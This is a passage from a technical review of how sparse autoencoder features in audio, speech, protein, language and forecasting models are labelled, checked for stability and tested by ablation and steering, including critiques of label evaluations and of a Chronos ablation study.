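The researchers wrote all four labels by hand as English phrases. Most people could probably use "Single Instrument, Single Note" to sort new clips. Musicians may have no technical term for that feature, just as programmers have none for the errors-in-code feature. The four features are better evidence of gaps in musical terminology than of concepts that people cannot describe.

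The piano label leaves the most uncertainty about what its feature responds to. Singh and colleagues suspect that the feature responds to rigid timing and compressed dynamics (a narrow range between soft and loud). If so, the label names a style that often has these properties without mentioning them. Someone who relied on it might expect the feature to be active on a romantic ballad by a live pianist and inactive on a mechanical-sounding recording in another style.

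Examples like these could hardly have shown an indescribable concept, because anyone who presents a feature in a paper has to name it. The automatic method has a similar problem. The prompt tells Gemini to find the feature all the clips share, and the required answer format has a field for its name. Gemini can report low confidence, but that wouldn't separate jumbled features from coherent ones that are hard to put into words. Singh and colleagues suggest treating the features as hypotheses about musical structure that music theorists could refine or reject.

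### Selecting features that are easy to describe

A second project gave its labels much better ratings. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D* (short for Audio Retrieve and Describe), studied Qwen2-Audio, a language model that also accepts sound. They wanted top clips in which a feature was active throughout, so they ranked clips by

$$r = \mu \cdot c$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average activity over the clip and $c$ is the share of the clip's tokens on which it is active. Suppose that a feature has an activity of 10 on 5 of the 100 tokens in one clip, and an activity of 1 on 50 of the 100 tokens in another. The average is 0.5 in both, but the first clip scores $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$ and the second scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The rule avoids clips chosen for one brief spike, at the price of favouring long sounds over short ones.

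Next, they measured how coherent each feature was:

$$m = \frac{E_H - E_L}{\sigma}$$

$E_H$ is the average CLAP similarity between pairs of the feature's four highest-ranked clips, $E_L$ is the same average for its four lowest-ranked clips, and $\sigma$ measures the spread. Faisal and colleagues kept the 5,000 features with the highest scores. One model then wrote a caption for each top clip, and another, given only the captions, summarised them into a name.

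Experts listened to the top clips of 50 randomly chosen concepts and rated the names from 0 to 5. The average was 4.29, compared with 2.13 when Faisal and colleagues applied the method to the model's own neurons instead of the autoencoder's features. The autoencoder evidently helped. But the 50 concepts came from features whose top clips were already similar according to CLAP, so the rating is weak evidence of how well the method names other features.

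Two invented features show what this selection can miss. One is active on barking dogs. Captions for its top clips would all mention barking, so CLAP places the clips close together and the feature passes. The other is active when one instrument plays slightly behind the beat, and its top clips are a samba, a jazz trio and two hip-hop tracks. Captions usually mention genre and instruments but not delays of a few hundredths of a second, so CLAP would probably place these clips far apart. The feature would then fail, although it responds to one thing and a drummer might notice it immediately. Even if it passed, the captions probably would not mention the timing, so the summarising model could not recover it.

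Faisal and colleagues also used CLAP in the evaluation, to compare their names with the experts' descriptions and to decide which names matched the reference concepts of a public sound collection. If CLAP is insensitive to some property of sound, features for that property will tend to drop out at the selection stage, and the evaluation won't reveal the loss.

*Human-CLAP* says it is "still unclarified" how closely CLAP follows human hearing. *RELATE* (2025) collected human ratings of how well texts match sounds and trained a model to predict them. This model followed the ratings more closely than two versions of CLAP did in most categories, especially for music.

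Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, show what can happen without a selection for coherence. Their model, Qwen3-TTS, imitates a voice from a short recording. They took 500 random features from one layer, excluding only those with too few examples, and asked Gemini to label each one from five clips that activated it strongly and five that didn't activate it. *AudioSAE* (2026), the closest earlier work, had used such labels only for qualitative inspection, whereas Diwan and colleagues put every feature through three tests:

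- Coherence: Gemini had to find the odd one out among ten activating clips and one other, in at least three of five trials.
- Label fit: using the label, Gemini had to sort 20 new clips into activating and non-activating with at least 75% accuracy.
- Stability: a label written afresh had to agree at least partly with the first one.

Only 92 of the 500 features (18%) passed all three tests. Of 500 random directions in the same layer, 17 also passed, so the tests are strict but not perfect. Even the labels that passed were only moderately useful to people. When human listeners used the labels to judge new clips, they were right 64.4% of the time for features that had passed and 51.0% for features that had failed, compared with 50% for guessing.

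The prompt told Gemini that a pattern could be "subtle, weird, mixed, or hard to name", so the failures did not come from an instruction to look for familiar categories. Still, 72 of the 92 successful features concerned types of voice, such as male narrators. When Diwan and colleagues extended the search to the whole layer, features that responded to at most five clusters of similar voices made up 19.5% of the candidates and 63.7% of those that passed. They offer two explanations. A model that clones voices may need many features for timbre, the characteristic sound of a voice, and timbre may be easier for Gemini to hear, describe and check. The 19.5% already reflects how many such features the model has, so the second explanation seems to account better for their high pass rate.

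Another speech model, CosyVoice3, allows a more direct comparison between words and sounds because it processes both. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) divided its features into those active mostly on the written instructions and transcript, those active mostly on speech, and a mixed group. Gemini labelled 668 features from each group and then rated how well new examples fitted the labels. The score was the chance that an example from the labelled feature got a higher rating than one from another feature, so guessing would give 0.5. Text features scored 0.921, speech features 0.653 and mixed features 0.558.

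The speech features may be less coherent than the text features. But the text examples also had the active word marked, such as "British" in a description of a speaker's accent, while Gemini had to find the relevant moment in a one-second clip of speech. Koriagin and colleagues add that the same model wrote and tested the labels, so systematic errors could have raised the scores.

### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

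A label that fits all of a feature's top clips may still be wrong about the rest of its activity. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 clips in a collection of 10,000, and its ten top clips are all cello solos, which suggests the label "solo cello". If we sort the 1,000 clips by activity and divide them into ten groups of 100, we might find 100 cello solos in the first group, 60 in the second, 40 in the third and none in the others. The label would then be wrong for the other 800 clips, which are of bassoons, humming and low synthesiser notes.

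If researchers test the label on the top ten clips and ten random inactive ones, it will be correct for nearly all of them. If they instead test it on 100 active clips, ten from each group, and 100 inactive ones, it will be correct for only 20 of the active clips and nearly all of the inactive ones, an accuracy of about 60%. "Low sustained notes" would be a better label, but nothing in the top ten clips would have suggested it.

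*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives examples of this pattern. One feature activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. Another activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle, and weakly on the word "shuttle" in other contexts and on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with one of the shuttles.

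*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning that explanations can score well and still be inaccurate. It examined 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, whose explanations, written by GPT-4, had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in the original evaluation. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the new texts that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the texts that activated it fitted the explanation.

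The original scores were high because they came from ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Five random texts will almost never include "2001", so the mistake goes unnoticed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) measured how much this sampling matters when the right explanation is known. For GPT-2 small, the correlation between explanation and activity scored 0.99 out of 1 at identifying the right explanations when calculated over all inputs, but 0.67 with only top and random inputs.

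In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested feature labels over the whole range of activity. For each of more than 500 features of the language model Gemma 2 9B, they took ten texts from each tenth of the range, plus 100 texts in which the feature was inactive. They compared labels based only on the examples that activated the feature most strongly with labels based on examples from the whole range.

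Labels from top examples were more specific than labels from the whole range of activations and better at ruling out inactive texts, but they missed more of the weaker activations. One feature got the label "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which suggests that the feature responds to spelling as well as meaning. The broader label raised accuracy from 74% to 93% on a test of whether a text activates the feature.

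Broader sampling doesn't always help. Another feature's top examples were clearly about food, and the label based on them was 89% accurate. Given examples from the whole range, the labelling model missed the pattern and wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing. Across all features, median accuracy on the same test was 72% for labels from top examples and 74% for labels from the whole range. Testing labels on the whole range therefore matters more than using it to write them.

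*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the labeller both top examples (up to ten) and examples from across the feature's activation range (five from each quarter), then tests the label on all four quarters. The test also includes texts on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. One model writes the labels and a different one tests them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows a feature more than one label. It groups examples from several levels of high activity by meaning and describes each group.

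The sound studies have not covered the full range of feature activity. Singh and colleagues used ten top clips per feature, and Faisal and colleagues used four. Koriagin and colleagues tested their labels on weaker examples than those used to write them, but only within each feature's top 20. Diwan and colleagues sampled more widely, though only from clips with activity well above the feature's average. No one knows how well any of these labels fit weaker activations. The protein descriptions that Claude wrote for Simon and Zou had a better basis in this respect, because Claude saw proteins from every level of feature activity.

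Labels can also be too broad, as with the neuron for "2000". Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for features that are narrower than their examples suggest, without relying on labels. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten more like them. Of 1,347 features with excellent label scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts. Poor imitation by the language model does not explain this result, because in a blind comparison people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it.

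In an early trial, Tian and colleagues added a written description of the feature to the examples, and the new texts were less likely to activate it than those based on the examples alone. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

Label scores also vary with arbitrary choices in how they are tested. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated four common tests on features from two language models while changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. Average scores were fairly stable, but scores for individual features were not. In three of the four tests, the ten best-labelled features in one random draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher counting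 the features without a good label could therefore get the number roughly right but identify the wrong features.

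## Whether unlabelled features belong to the model, the method or the data

Even a reliable list of unlabelled features would not show where they come from. Some may reflect concepts that the model has and people lack, but others may have one of three more ordinary explanations. The autoencoder may have produced the feature by accident, in which case a second training run would probably not produce it again. The feature may reflect a pattern in the input that would show up in almost any network, even an untrained one. Or it may combine several patterns or capture only part of one. Researchers have tested all three explanations, mostly on language models.

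### Training the autoencoder again

A sparse autoencoder starts training with random weights determined by a number called the seed. The seed has nothing to do with the model under study, so a feature that depends on the seed is hard to attribute to the model.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had about 33,000 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, with only the random seed changed. The features come out in a different order each time, so they matched features between the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical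 and 0 if they are at right angles.

They paired the features once by encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, and once by decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With more runs on Pythia, some of the other features found partners, but after nine runs about 35% of features still appeared in only one.

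This comparison doesn't use words, so it works equally well for proteins or sound. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies it to networks that solve physics equations, and also matches two random dictionaries of the same size to measure the chance level. That level is above zero because the algorithm picks the best matches available. *AudioSAE* found that over half of the features in audio models recurred across seeds, but it used a different measure, so audio features aren't necessarily more stable.

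A feature that appears in only one run may still respond to something real in the data. In the Pythia runs, features that recurred more often had better-scoring labels on average, but some that appeared only once had excellent labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. Legal texts do contain abbreviated country names, so the other autoencoder may have learned no feature for them or divided them among several features.

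Features can also fail to reappear in another training run because the autoencoder saw too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs on the language model Gemma 2 2B with a run on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features strictly matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although even the shortest run reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the 500-million-token run.

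The type of autoencoder also matters. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with a sparsity penalty than with a rule that keeps only the $K$ largest activities. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder, which computes all activities in a single step, with a separate search for the best activities on each input. This made the directions 17.6% and the activities 35.9% more consistent across seeds than the average of six ordinary autoencoders. Some of the instability therefore comes from the encoder and could disappear with better methods.

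On the other hand, features may recur for uninteresting reasons. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that one type of autoencoder earned its reputation for stability from runs that began with identical decoders. Two runs that start from the same directions may end up close together because neither moved far. Cosines can also be high because all the directions in a dictionary share a large component. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the directions can be fairly stable while the activities are not, so it is worth checking that a feature and its partner are active on the same inputs.

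Changing the size of the dictionary is a similar test. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained dictionaries of eight sizes on GPT-2 small. In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these new features was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest directions in the smallest dictionary was only about 0.3.

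Leask and colleagues then added features from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, one at a time. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Features with close counterparts tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. So a feature's absence from a small dictionary is not evidence that the feature is an accident.

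### Networks with random weights

A feature that appears in every run may still show nothing about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models in which they had replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge which highlighted tokens activated that feature.

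For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each token, so the same word got different numbers each time. Label scores then fell close to chance. The high scores of the random networks therefore seem to depend on a consistent relation between tokens and activity, which doesn't require learning.

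One explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words appear rarely. A random network scrambles its input but can keep this structure, and the autoencoder then recovers it. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks add sparsity of their own, and leave open which effect matters more.

An unlabelled feature could also come from the input rather than from anything the model has learned. Suppose that a protein model only gives every run of six amino acids its own random list of numbers. In a protein with two identical domains, the same lists occur in the same order in both, so a feature could be active at the same place in each. A biologist might think the model recognises an unknown kind of domain. The repeat is real, but anyone could find it by comparing the two stretches of sequence. In a real example, Simon and Zou's shuffled version of ESM-2 produced features for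 single amino acids, which came from the input.

To find a difference that label scores miss, Heap and colleagues measured how a feature's activity is spread over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity in its top examples that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there were more abstract. In the random networks it was generally lower, and the features didn't become more complex from layer to layer. Measuring entropy requires no labels, but a high value alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. Entropy was also high when Heap and colleagues replaced the tokens with noise, and it would be high for a jumbled feature.

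Heap and colleagues do not claim that trained models lack meaningful features. Random weights also led to clearly lower label scores in the smaller Pythia models. They cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so it cannot be identified from any single symbol in the record of a game. Random networks may be less likely to produce features for concepts like this, which would make the control more informative for them.

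Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder without changing the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some weights at random values or kept the feature directions close to random ones. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and were about as good for making targeted changes to the model's output.

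Training could still change the "close to random" features substantially. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The result therefore shows that good label scores don't require a well-fitted dictionary, but it doesn't show that the restricted features were arbitrary.

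Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of them, while accounting for 71% of the variation. The best type recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder could easily miss a concept that a model rarely uses and still reconstruct the model's activity well.

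### Mixtures and fragments

The remaining explanation is that the feature is real but the wrong unit to name. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose a model represents "pet" as the direction $(1, 0, 0)$, "dog" as $(0, 1, 0)$ and "cat" as $(0, 0, 1)$. A text about a dog then produces the activity $(1, 1, 0)$, and a text about a cat produces $(1, 0, 1)$.

If the dictionary has room for only one feature, the best direction lies between these two, and the feature is active on both kinds of text. With two features, one can point along $(1, 1, 0)$ and the other along $(1, 0, 1)$. The dictionary now reconstructs both kinds of text perfectly but no longer has a feature for pets in general. Researchers call this feature splitting.

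If the data also include texts about other pets, with the activity $(1, 0, 0)$, a third feature could point in that direction. It could be a general pet feature if separate dog and cat features were active alongside it. But reconstructing a dog text from "pet" and "dog" incurs a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$, while the combined feature incurs only $\sqrt{2}\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a third feature that is inactive on dogs and cats. This is absorption, as with the feature for words that start with S. English speakers could work out where the gaps are from top examples such as hamsters, parrots and goldfish, but a protein feature with two such gaps might seem to have no pattern.

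Splitting can also leave a familiar concept without a label, as in Biohub's metal-binding example. If four features each match a different quarter of a protein annotation exactly, together they match it perfectly, but each has an F1 score of only 0.4, below the 0.5 that Simon and Zou required.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) deal with this by matching each annotation to a small group of features. They pick the feature that fits best, set aside the cases it covers, and look for another that fits the rest. On bird photographs with detailed annotations, groups of up to three features consistently matched better than single ones. Larger dictionaries are more likely to produce a match by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

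The researchers then edited the photographs to change one attribute at a time, for example by adding spots to a bird's plain breast. If a feature matched to spots really responds to them, it should switch on after the edit. With one common type of autoencoder, features from larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, up to a point, but responded to the edits much less reliably, so some of the matches were probably coincidences. Because the edits test for a known concept, they are hard to use when nobody knows what the concept is.

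The opposite problem is a feature that combines several concepts. Leask and colleagues looked for such features by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary, which broke each direction into a sum of about four parts. The parts of an "Einstein" feature included scientists, famous people, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An unlabelled feature might likewise consist of parts that people can name, although the parts in this study accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions.

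Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of dictionary is likely to give a unique and complete list of indivisible features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every activity is an exact sum of at most $K$ "atomic" features, and prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that is equally exact must sometimes use at least $2K$. They also prove that a well-trained dictionary of $m$ features recovers atomic feature $i$ if

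$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the feature is active, $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all atomic features beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer features pass the threshold. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that $K$ is chosen correctly.

If this is right, splitting should reverse in large dictionaries, and Peng and colleagues found examples of this in two models that represent texts as lists of numbers. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to inputs that start with "a". It was active on 88–100% of the inputs in each of the groups starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the closest equivalent was active on only 24–39% of the inputs in three of these groups, which had features of their own. With 131,072 features, a general "a" feature was again active on 93–100%,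 alongside the specific ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per input as the largest. This fits the pet example, where a general feature is possible only if a second feature can be active with it.

Large dictionaries also separated some features that mixed several meanings. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 features was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. Its direction was roughly a sum of several directions in the largest dictionary, which separated these meanings. Researchers could check whether an unlabelled feature is a similar sum without having words for its parts.

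About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. This figure is not directly comparable with the lower 30–42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because Peng and colleagues matched only decoder directions and started from much smaller dictionaries. Both studies found that common features are more likely to have matches. The theory gives the weakest support for the stability of rare features, and Peng and colleagues have yet to test it on the inner layers of language models, where most of the evidence for instability comes from.

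Overlapping directions are sometimes taken as a sign of mixing, but Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only when both features are active. They define the interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activities on those inputs. With a cosine of 0.5, two features that are never active together have no interference. If they are active together on 10% of inputs with an average product of 1, the interference is 0.05. It also depends on the design of the autoencoder, since some designs push features that are active together towards right angles and others let them overlap. Two overlapping features are therefore not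 necessarily related in the model.

An unlabelled feature's share of the activity also matters. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features with the largest share of the activity tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant. The ten most frequently active features made up about 8% of the activity on an input in the typical dictionary, and over 30% in some. Unlabelled features can therefore be a small fraction of a dictionary but account for a much larger fraction of its activity.

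### Whether unstable features are useful

Some researchers reply that a feature can be useful even if it doesn't recur. Paulo and Belrose themselves recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activity, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing whichever size suits the task.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial activity with 80 features that were easy to tell apart and 20 that all lay in a single plane. The 80 nearly always returned with a new seed, while the other 20 returned only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself can still be stable. Two autoencoders might learn different axes for a plane that the model really uses, just as a position on a map can be given by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west. Individual features would then fail to recur, and researchers would have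 to compare the planes instead.

Whether instability matters depends on the claim. If an unstable feature in a protein model suggests a new binding site, a laboratory can test the site whether or not the feature appears with another seed. But if the claim is that the model has a concept unknown to biology, and the feature appears in one run out of nine, the concept may be one arbitrary axis among many. To support that claim, either the feature or the plane around it should recur across runs.

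### Checks for an unlabelled feature

Most of the checks compare directions or activities, so they need no words.

| Check | What a failure would suggest | Does it need words? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with different starting weights and look for a partner that has a similar direction and is active on the same inputs, more often than chance | An accident of one run, or an arbitrary axis in a stable plane | No |
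| Look for the feature in larger dictionaries that allow enough active features per input | A compound, or a general feature with gaps | No |
| Compare its activity with that of features from the same network with random weights | A pattern in the input that requires no learning | No |
| Look for other features that cover neighbouring cases | A fragment of a split concept | Only if the concept comes from annotations |
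| Ask a person or a model to find the odd one out among its examples, including weak ones | A mixture of unrelated patterns | No label, but the judge has to notice the pattern |
| Change one property of an input and see whether the feature responds | A coincidental match | Usually, since someone has to choose the property |

The comparison with a random network has to use the features' activity, because directions in two different networks don't share a coordinate system. A feature can fail the odd-one-out test, which Diwan and colleagues used on speech, because the judge cannot detect the pattern. Rare features will often fail the retraining check whatever they represent, so it is worth repeating the check with more data before dismissing one.

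## Changing a feature without naming it

A feature can pass all of these checks and still make no difference to what the model does. To find out whether it matters, researchers change the feature and watch the output, which requires no label. Ablation sets the feature to zero. Steering strengthens or weakens it, as researchers have done with features of music models and concepts in a chess program. If $x$ is the network's activity, $f_i(x)$ the activity of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, then

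$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad\qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. The rest of the network then runs on the changed activity.

Suppose researchers ablate a feature in a model that forecasts electricity demand, and the forecasts fall by 5%. They now know that the feature pushes forecasts upwards, but not whether it responds to cold weather, working days or a faulty meter.

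Steering results also need a comparison. *TimeSAE* reports that some features of the forecasting model MOMENT work as "orthogonal control knobs", which shift forecasts in a predictable, linear way. But a small push in almost any direction has a roughly linear effect. If $g$ is the rest of the network and $J$ is the table of its sensitivities at $x$, then

$$g(x + \alpha d) \approx g(x) + \alpha J d$$

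so doubling $\alpha$ doubles the shift even when $d$ is random. A better sign that the feature is special is a larger or more specific effect than that of random directions of the same length.

### Ablating the features of Chronos

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, ablated features from a mostly unlabelled dictionary. Chronos is a family of Amazon models that continue a series of numbers, such as sales or temperatures. Mishra trained autoencoders on six layers of a version with 710 million parameters, which gave 49,152 features. Only 17.2% of them received one of ten labels for patterns in time, and the share ranged from 3.1% to 59.8% across layers.

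Mishra then ablated 392 features one at a time and measured the change in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for forecasts that give a range of possible values. If $y$ is the true value, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

Lower scores are better. If the true value is 12, a forecast that gives equal chances to 10 and 14 scores $2 - 1 = 1$, while one that gives 14 a 100% chance scores 2.

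CRPS rose in all 392 ablations, which Mishra takes to confirm that every ablated feature is causally relevant. The largest rise, 38.61, came from the middle of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the past values. Only 25.8% of the features in that layer had labels. If the ablations are sound, anyone who studied only labelled features would have skipped about three quarters of the features in the most influential layer.

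Mishra also concludes that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising repeating patterns. This conclusion depends on the labels as well as on ablation, because ablation alone doesn't show what a feature responds to. The labels cover only a quarter of the layer.

### A cost shared by every ablation

Two results cast doubt on the claim that every feature matters. In one run of 200 ablations, CRPS rose by 2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Features usually differ widely in how often and how strongly they are active, so it would be surprising if 200 of them mattered almost equally. Mishra also removed features together, and the error only went from 3.59 to 3.58 as the number removed grew to 200. If each feature accounted for a rise of about 2.37, removing many of them should have raised the error far more than removing one.

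A likely explanation is that most of the rise came from the autoencoder. To ablate a feature, Mishra replaced the model's activity $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, minus that feature. Write $\hat{x}_{-i}$ for the result and $E$ for the forecast error. The rise then has two parts:

$$E(\hat{x}_{-i}) - E(x) = \big[E(\hat{x}) - E(x)\big] + \big[E(\hat{x}_{-i}) - E(\hat{x})\big]$$

The first bracket is the error caused by using an imperfect reconstruction, and it is the same for every feature in the layer. Only the second bracket depends on the feature.

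In a made-up example, the intact model has an error of 1.20 and the full reconstruction has an error of 3.55. Removing feature A from the reconstruction raises the error to 3.57, and removing feature B instead raises it to 3.60. These errors are 2.37 and 2.40 higher than the intact model's, which makes the two features look about equally important. But they are only 0.02 and 0.05 higher than the full reconstruction's, so by that measure both features matter little, and B matters more than twice as much as A.

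This explanation is an inference from the published figures. Running Chronos on the reconstruction with every feature left in would test it directly, but the study lacks that control. The explanation would also account for why forecasts improved as more features were removed from the final encoder layer, a result that Mishra calls paradoxical. If the reconstruction had already made the forecasts much worse, every ablation would count as harmful compared with the intact model, even one that slightly improved on the reconstruction.

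Some of the findings may still hold. The shared reconstruction error doesn't explain differences between features in the same layer, so the feature behind the rise of 38.61 could still be important if its neighbours had much smaller effects. Comparisons between layers are less reliable, because each layer has its own autoencoder with its own reconstruction error.

The abstract in the programme of ICLR, a machine learning conference, still contains the claim about every feature. Later papers have repeated the result or built on it without mentioning the problem. For instance, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) credits the study with "revealing causal feature hierarchies".

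### Ablations with better controls

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, ran the comparison missing from the Chronos study, using a smaller forecasting model called PatchTST. They removed one feature at a time from the reconstruction and measured how much the forecast differed from the one based on the full reconstruction. They also paired each feature with a control feature that was active about as often.

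Across three datasets, removing features shared by several variables changed forecasts 2.04 to 2.40 times as much as removing their controls. For features specific to one variable, the ratios were 2.97, 1.30 and 1.06, and in the last case removing the features had barely more effect than removing the controls. Liu and Xie had picked features whose activity followed a measurable property of the series, so the ratios aren't representative of features in general. They still show that features can differ in importance after accounting for the effect of the reconstruction, which all removals share. As another control, Liu and Xie subtracted the feature from the original activity, which avoids using the reconstruction.

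Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, measured the effect of reconstruction separately in a single-layer version of PatchTST. Replacing the activity with its reconstruction changed the forecast error by between about −1% and +3.3%. Yıldırım then amplified the ten most active features fivefold. The forecasts moved by 0.031 on average and at most 0.061, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of the data, so a feature can evidently be very active without being influential.

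PatchTST is far smaller than Chronos, but larger forecasting models also seem to have redundant parts. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* found redundant components in the middle layers of leading models, and all the models tolerated large ablations. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) found blocks of layers with similar activity and used this to prune models and make them faster. Its 2024 preprint lists Chronos among its three main models. It would be surprising if such models could do without whole components but needed every one of 392 features.

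Redundancy also makes small effects hard to interpret. If two features do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would cause serious damage. An ablation with no effect therefore shows only that the model can work without that feature. *AudioSAE* gives an example from speech models. One or two features were enough to tell a vowel from the others, but the team had to remove 1,152 of 6,144 features before a classifier could barely recognise the letter "A". With a more constrained classifier, removing 160 to 400 features was enough to erase a vowel, so the number also depends on the classifier.

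### Steering Whisper with features chosen by regression

*AudioSAE* also contains one of the clearest cases of usefully changing features without naming them. Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none, and may then transcribe words that nobody said. The team wanted to reduce these false detections. Labels would have had limited use because the team's automatic labeller mostly missed phonetic detail, for example describing a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking".

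Instead, they ran Whisper on recordings without speech and noted where it put the probability of "no speech" below 0.5. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict these mistakes from the activity of the features. The regression gives each feature $j$ a coefficient $\beta_j$, which is positive if the feature tends to be active when Whisper is wrong. They kept the 100 features with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, and pushed each one in the opposite direction:

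$$f_j \rightarrow f_j - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)$$

Nobody had to know what any of the 100 features responded to. The table gives the share of recordings in which Whisper falsely detected speech and the share of words it got wrong on LibriSpeech, a collection of clearly read audiobooks.

| Test | Whisper alone | Autoencoder inserted, no steering | Steered, $\alpha = 1$ | Steered, $\alpha = 3$ |
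|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections, Musan (noise) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
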